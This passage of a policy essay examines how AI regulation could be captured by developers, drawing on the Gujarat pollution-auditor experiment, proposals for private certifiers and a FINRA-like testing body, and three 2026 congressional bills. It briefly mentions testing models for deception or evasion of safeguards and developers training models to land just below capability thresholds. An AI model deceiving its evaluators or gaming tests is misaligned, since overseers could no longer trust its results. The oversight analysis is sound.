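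These costs make the companies' warnings harder to dismiss as marketing, but the costs may be smaller than they look. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, and safety researchers can use the model in the meantime. Parekh reports that the company describes its voluntary steps as experiments, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. That rise is weak evidence, since it may reflect other news, but the brokerage Wedbush also expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes.

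In his account of Anthropic's strategy, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that competitors then became more interested in adopting it. If so, a delay can attract skilled staff and loyal customers even though it costs money. That is a welcome incentive for safety, but it means that a sacrifice does not by itself prove that a company is acting against its interests.

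### How to tell sincere support from strategic support

A company that supports regulation only for strategic reasons should lose interest when a bill stops helping it. The best evidence of a company's motives is therefore how it responds to specific terms, especially those that affect it differently from its competitors.

Anthropic's position on state law is one such test. If Anthropic wanted a mild federal law to head off harsher ones, as Philip Morris did in 2001, it should want that law to override state laws. OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws in 2025. Lotz reported that Amodei's November essay instead called for a federal law that lets states be stricter on most matters. This counts against the idea that Anthropic is trying to limit its own obligations. It is more compatible with the idea that the company wants to burden competitors, who would also have to obey the state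 laws.

The timing of the calls is harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and would take control in January, so regulation looked more likely and any large developer had a reason to help shape it. Anthropic had published its framework five months before the election, when the administration was resisting new laws, which suggests it was not simply following the political mood. OpenAI's position has changed more often. It asked for licensing in 2023, warned against approval requirements in 2025 and asked for agreed limits in 2026, so its support should count for less until it endorses the text of a bill.

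The waiting period could provide another test of sincerity in 2027. If Congress applied it only to the leading company, a leader that wanted protection from competitors would try to extend it to everyone, while a sincere supporter might accept a temporary disadvantage. But a sincere supporter could also argue that every developer should wait, because a slightly less advanced model can be dangerous too. Telling the two apart would require comparing the company's stated reasons with what it told its investors and lobbyists in private.

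The subscribers' lawsuit could produce that evidence, as legal action against Philip Morris did. If the court allows the AI case to proceed, the plaintiffs could demand emails and planning documents from four leading developers. Those might show whether executives discussed the slowdown mainly as a way to prevent accidents or as a way to save money and keep their lead.

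## Ways to make AI regulation harder to capture

Regulators seldom learn why a company supports a rule, but they can design rules that work reasonably well even if every company acts only in its own interests. Much depends on who checks the companies' work, and some of the best evidence on how to choose and pay these people comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

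In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, which created a conflict of interest. The court tried to limit this by barring audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and requiring auditors to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could also lose their certification for filing false reports.

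These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

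The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group went on hiring its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
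- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors.

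| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution when the plant had not hired them, so the result cannot be due to better auditors joining the experiment.

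About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

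Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also probably depended on one another. An assigned auditor could still have taken a bribe if nobody re-checked the work, and a plant could still have looked for a lenient auditor if it had been free to choose. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

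India issued national environmental audit rules in August 2025. According to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, the rules provide for random assignment of auditors, and the outcome will depend partly on whether auditors are capable and independent. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could damage the auditors' credibility.

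### Evaluators chosen by AI developers

Third-party evaluators, which test AI models or review developers' safety claims, often have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. If a developer can choose its evaluator and decline to renew the contract, an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would have required each large developer to hire at least one evaluator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

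A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat system. Suppose five developers each need an evaluation that costs $3 million. The regulator could collect $18 million from them, spend $15 million on evaluators that it assigns to the developers, and use the other $3 million to repeat some of the tests. The developers would still pay for the evaluations, but none of them could reward an evaluator for a favourable report.

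Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them have worked for the developers or taken their money. A new evaluator would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A non-renewable term of two or three years would give evaluators time to learn without giving them a reason to please the developer.

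Re-checks would be harder still, because the result of a test for dangerous AI abilities can depend on how much time and skill the testers bring to it, whereas two competent people who measure pollution from the same chimney should get similar numbers. A bonus for matching the re-check could also encourage every evaluator to run the same standard tests and ignore anything unusual. The regulator could instead hide known flaws in a test version of a model and see which evaluators find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper with a similar idea, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether an inspector reports it.

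Evaluators embedded in a developer's offices could see much more than outsiders do, including late design changes and bad test results of the kind that Boeing's employees did not pass on to the FAA. But they would also spend every day with the people they were judging, whereas a Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment shows that better incentives can overcome some of this bias, though its auditors had much less contact with the plants than embedded evaluators would have with a developer.

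Social ties can contribute to capture even without a contract. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as people in the industry. Rotating embedded evaluators between companies and having an outside team review their findings would help. The evaluators would also need a legal right to stay after making a critical report.

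### Private certifiers that compete for developers

Under some proposals, private organisations would do most of the checking and the government would supervise them. In the 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested that governments license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to choose one and could switch to another that offered a cheaper or more efficient service.

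Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, offers a version of this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), partly as an answer to capture. He argues that regulated firms often shape rules through regular contact with officials who rely on their expertise, but he thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for laws that would shield them from competition. He worries at least as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and other groups whose work AI could replace. A single powerful agency would give these groups one place to lobby for limits on AI, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI system's advice. Railways were in much the same position when they benefited from the limits on competing trucks that Stigler described.

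Ball's scheme would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private certifiers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. Injured people can no longer sue a certified developer for harm caused by customers who misused its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
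4. A certifier can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, since one careless member could cause all the others to lose their protection. It could also give careful developers a reason to complain about careless ones.

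The threat might be too weak, though. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier saves it $20 million a year in safety work. If the developer would lose one year of protection when the certifier's licence was revoked, using the lenient certifier saves it money on average whenever the chance of revocation is below 10% a year. A developer that could quickly join another certifier would lose even less. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered most of the industry, because this would punish careful developers too.

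Competition between certifiers also brings back the freedom to choose one's auditor, which the Gujarat experiment took away from plants. Ball expects certifiers to compete by finding cheaper and better ways to check AI systems, perhaps with AI's help. But a developer can easily see what a certifier charges and how much work it demands, while the public may not learn for years whether its checks were any good.

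Credit rating agencies show how such a market can go wrong. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the results:

- Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts sold to investors. The agency's internal monitoring team judged them more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.
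- Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if agencies favoured their clients. Reform has been modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which borrowers would pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder to withhold payment over a bad rating, but borrowers could still take their next deal to another agency. Congress also restricted the other services that rating agencies and auditors can sell to the companies they assess. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

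To reduce the risk of certifiers becoming too close to the industry, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares they hold in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These are sensible precautions, but they don't address a certifier's need for customers. He also mentions the Frontier Model Forum as a private body that already helps developers share sensitive information. Leading developers founded the forum, so it is a poor example of independence.

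The commission could solve much of the problem by assigning developers to certifiers. It could preserve some competition by sending more developers to certifiers whose tests had proved reliable, but it would then have to measure reliability, which is the hardest part.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would similarly have let private organisations certify AI developers in return for some protection from lawsuits. Such protection makes capture more harmful to the public, because if a certifier is too lenient, people injured through misuse of a model lose the benefit of a proper inspection and may also lose their right to compensation. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, or let courts presume that a certified developer was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise. Either change would leave injured people with some remedy if the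 certifier failed.

### Hassabis's proposal for a single testing body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one national body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

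The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above set thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and wherever it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that they were deceiving people or evading their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a Frontier-class model in the United States only if it passed. Less capable models would be exempt.

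Hassabis wants most of the body's funding to come from the industry, because it would need expensive computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. FINRA's example and the Gujarat experiment both suggest that industry funding does not have to lead to capture. If every developer must pay into a common fund and none can choose another tester, a developer cannot get leniency by threatening to take its business elsewhere. In this respect the proposal is better protected against capture than Ball's system of competing certifiers.

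The developers could still pressure the body together, and by Olson's logic they would find it easier to organise because there would be only a handful of them. If five developers each contributed $100 million voluntarily, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. Congress could prevent this by setting the fees in law and making payment compulsory from the start, even while testing was still voluntary.

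The board's membership is another weak point. In his text, Hassabis proposes a board that "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, which would be true even if developers held most of the seats. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. A law should explicitly require an independent majority and say who appoints the members, since an "independent" member chosen by the developers might not be very independent.

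Developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis says the body should eventually create its own held-out tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train their models to pass. This would be a valuable safeguard, but he sets no date for it, and until then developers could recommend tests that their own models handle well. The benchmarks that define a frontier model would need protection too, because a developer close to the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Hassabis thinks developers would want the prestige of being called a "Frontier Lab", which might discourage this. But that prestige could also help the largest companies win customers.

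Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations like FINRA. That may make it a legally convenient choice, but a financial regulator would need new expertise to judge whether a test for biological danger was too easy.

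Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis's competitors praised the plan, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and that Jack Clark called it "excellent". Approval from so many companies with a stake in the plan is a reason to examine its details, but a good plan could also win their approval. The companies may prefer predictable tests to the sudden interventions of June 2026. Their reaction to compulsory fees, an independent majority and secret tests would be more informative.

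### Expertise and money inside the regulator

A government that supervises private testers needs staff who can tell good testing from bad. Expert staff also make the regulator less dependent on companies for information. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical capacity in government and publicly funding more of the country's AI infrastructure. They mention fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and improving pay and working conditions to make government careers more attractive.

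Governments can hire capable people to oversee AI. Ball, who is generally sceptical of government regulators, accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes had by most accounts done so by early 2025. He is more worried about funding. His main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls had support from both parties, yet Congress underfunded the bureau and left it with outdated computer systems.

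Experts told Wei and colleagues that outside organisations, including companies, have sometimes filled such gaps by funding technical staff in government. These staff may give excellent advice, and companies have a legitimate interest in avoiding badly written rules. But one former congressional staffer said that added technical expertise sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That is a benefit if those proposals are unworkable, but the public can't easily tell when a company is helping to pay for the advice.

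A compulsory fee on developers would give the regulator a more secure income than yearly votes in Congress, but whether it reduced capture would depend on how the fee was set. If the regulator had to renegotiate the fee with the industry every few years, companies could ask for favours in return. A fixed percentage of AI revenue, set by law, would leave less to bargain over. It would also raise more money as the industry grew and would cost small companies little. Congress could still cut the regulator's budget under pressure from the industry, but it would have to change the law to do so.

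At the FAA, managers overruled their own specialists, a problem that more staff and money alone would not have solved. An agency can make such decisions easier to challenge by recording specialists' objections and requiring managers to answer them in writing. Wei and colleagues also mention outside watchdogs and independent reviews of proposed rules.

### Officials who later work for the industry

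An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it. The best-known evidence is a 2018 study of American patent examiners by the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann. They found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and this leniency led the patent office to grant lower-quality patents.

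This is stronger evidence than a single official's change of job, because the patent office makes many similar decisions that researchers can compare. An AI regulator would make far fewer decisions, each about a different model, so outsiders would struggle to detect the same bias. Patent examiners also differ from AI specialists in many ways, so the effect may be larger or smaller among AI specialists.

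Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues in early 2024 disagreed about how serious the problem already was in AI. Some thought it was not yet important, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to enforce. One predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another pointed out that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This is suggestive but does not show that the aide arranged the extra seat.

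Wei and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and better enforcement of existing limits. One of their interviewees said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest. But a long ban on industry jobs could keep good people out of government altogether. AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, so two years away from the industry could badly damage a specialist's career. A regulator could reduce this harm by paying former staff during a shorter ban, or by barring them only from companies whose models they had judged.

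### Public comments and public-interest groups

Companies gain influence over regulators partly because nobody else follows the details. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to take violators to court. A group with these powers could expose a regulator that had become too friendly with the industry. Companies might try to influence the group instead, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

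This idea would be hard to apply to AI, because a regulator could not share every detail of a dangerous ability or a security flaw with campaigners. It could give a few vetted representatives access to sensitive material and publish the rest, including companies' arguments and the reasons for each decision. The groups would also need money from sources without a stake in AI. Wei and colleagues recommend such independent funding, and suggest involving outsiders before officials draft a rule, since early choices shape later ones.

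American agencies already invite anyone to comment on many proposed rules. Companies could abuse this process through what scholars call "information capture", burying officials in technical material that only the industry can understand. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used AI models to extract the sources that each comment cited, checked samples by hand and compared groups, adjusting for comment length.

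| Type of commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 times as many |
| Individual | 0.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| University | 2.4 times |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone.

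They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did. About half of business comments contained at least one such citation, but after statistical correction no group differed reliably from another. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. An agency that wants to avoid relying on one organisation's evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whatever kind of organisation submitted it.

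Citation counts are a rough measure of influence, because a company can supply valuable internal data without citing anything, and a comment with fifty references may persuade nobody. The study could not measure how the comments affected regulators, since many of the proposals had not led to rules. It also left out more than 10,000 very short submissions, most of them from individuals. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence their comments cite. The low citation counts do not show this, because a company might present its evidence in meetings with officials instead.

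Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency referred to a public comment, it did not change the rule's binding text in response. Inviting public comment is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. It works better if the agency must also disclose its private meetings with companies, although one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected such disclosure to be only slightly effective.

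### Rules that expire

If a rule has an expiry date, legislators must decide again whether it is worth keeping. An expiry date could have ended the airline licensing system long before 1978, or at least made its defenders explain why the Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airlines.

Expiry dates work best on rules that protect incumbents, because the protection ends unless the incumbents can win another vote. But expiry dates can also make it easier for companies to weaken safety rules. If a safety rule lapses after five years, companies that dislike it need only block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing a law. Legislators could put expiry dates on exemptions and barriers to entry while leaving basic safety duties in force. For a rule that both restricts entry and protects safety, such as a licence, they could require a public review every few years but keep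 the rule in force if Congress failed to act.

### Safeguards in the three congressional proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. In July, Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, had described the oldest proposal as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The table summarises how Hashim and colleagues compared the three proposals after the oldest one's sponsor had revised it.

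| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main approach | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Notable feature for capture | Leaves the most to the regulator's judgement | Gives the regulator the most direct control over who can enter the market | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people |

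The SAFE AI Act most clearly addresses the problem of who pays the checker, because its embedded evaluators would work for the government. A developer could not drop an evaluator after a bad report, but it could still offer them a better-paid job, so limits on later employment would matter more here than in the other two proposals. The liability rule adds protection that does not depend on the regulator, since an injured person could sue even if officials had been too lenient. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give the agency time to hire specialists but would also let companies lobby for changes before the measures took effect.

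The MONITOR Act would turn the government's informal control over model releases into a formal licensing system, but officials could still use licensing to keep newcomers out. Congress could reduce this risk by making safety the only ground for refusing a license, setting deadlines for decisions and requiring written reasons.

The FRONTIER Act is less likely to create such a barrier but easier to weaken. Without binding standards, a regulator under industry pressure could ask for very little and still obey the law.

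None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a useful safeguard against weakened regulation, because companies that won over the federal regulator would still have to follow the laws of California and New York. It gives less protection against barriers to entry, because a state cannot let in a company that the federal regulator has kept out of the market.

All three proposals would place the regulator in the department that, on a doubtful legal basis, forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. A separate commission whose members served fixed terms would be harder for a president to direct. But the Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission and still protected airlines for decades, so Congress would need safeguards against influence from the industry as well as the White House.

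### Whether having no regulator avoids capture

If there is no AI regulator, companies cannot capture one, officials cannot refuse a newcomer's licence, and small companies do not pay to comply with rules that larger ones designed. This is an advantage for someone who mainly fears barriers to entry, though the largest developers would still benefit from their money, computing power and customers.

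Having no regulator is much less of an advantage for someone who fears that companies will weaken the rules. If a developer lobbies for years against mandatory tests and succeeds, nobody tests its models unless it agrees. If there is no regulator, the developer gets the same result without lobbying. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this kind of outcome.

Some invented figures show how the choice depends on which kind of capture is more likely.

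| | Harm prevented | Cost to the public | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that resists capture | $80 billion | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| Regulator whose rules companies have weakened | $30 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Regulator that mainly protects incumbents | $10 billion | $40 billion | –$30 billion |
| No regulator | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If companies are certain to capture the regulator in one of these two ways, then on these figures the public would be better off without a regulator only if the chance that it would mainly protect incumbents were above about 45%. Any chance that the regulator would resist capture strengthens the case for having one. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous, or that barriers to entry do more harm, would reach a different threshold.

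A weakened regulator could also be worse than none if it gives false assurance, a risk the table leaves out. Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors told the regulator that nearly every plant met the limit for airborne particles when most did not. A lenient AI regulator could similarly reassure customers about an unsafe model, and they might take less care than if nobody had approved it. The harm would be greater under a scheme like Ball's, in which approval also limits people's right to sue.

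A weak regulator can improve. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to shut plants down, so pollution fell soon after the audits became more honest. A country with no AI regulator would have to create an agency, staff it and give it legal powers before better information could have the same effect. Companies would also have grown used to working without rules. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements for years because enforcers did not understand the technology. Each year without enforcement, the expert said, made the lack of it seem more normal.

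Without an AI law, developers would not necessarily be in charge, as the US government showed when it restricted two companies' models in June 2026. Companies could still seek favours from the officials who made such decisions.
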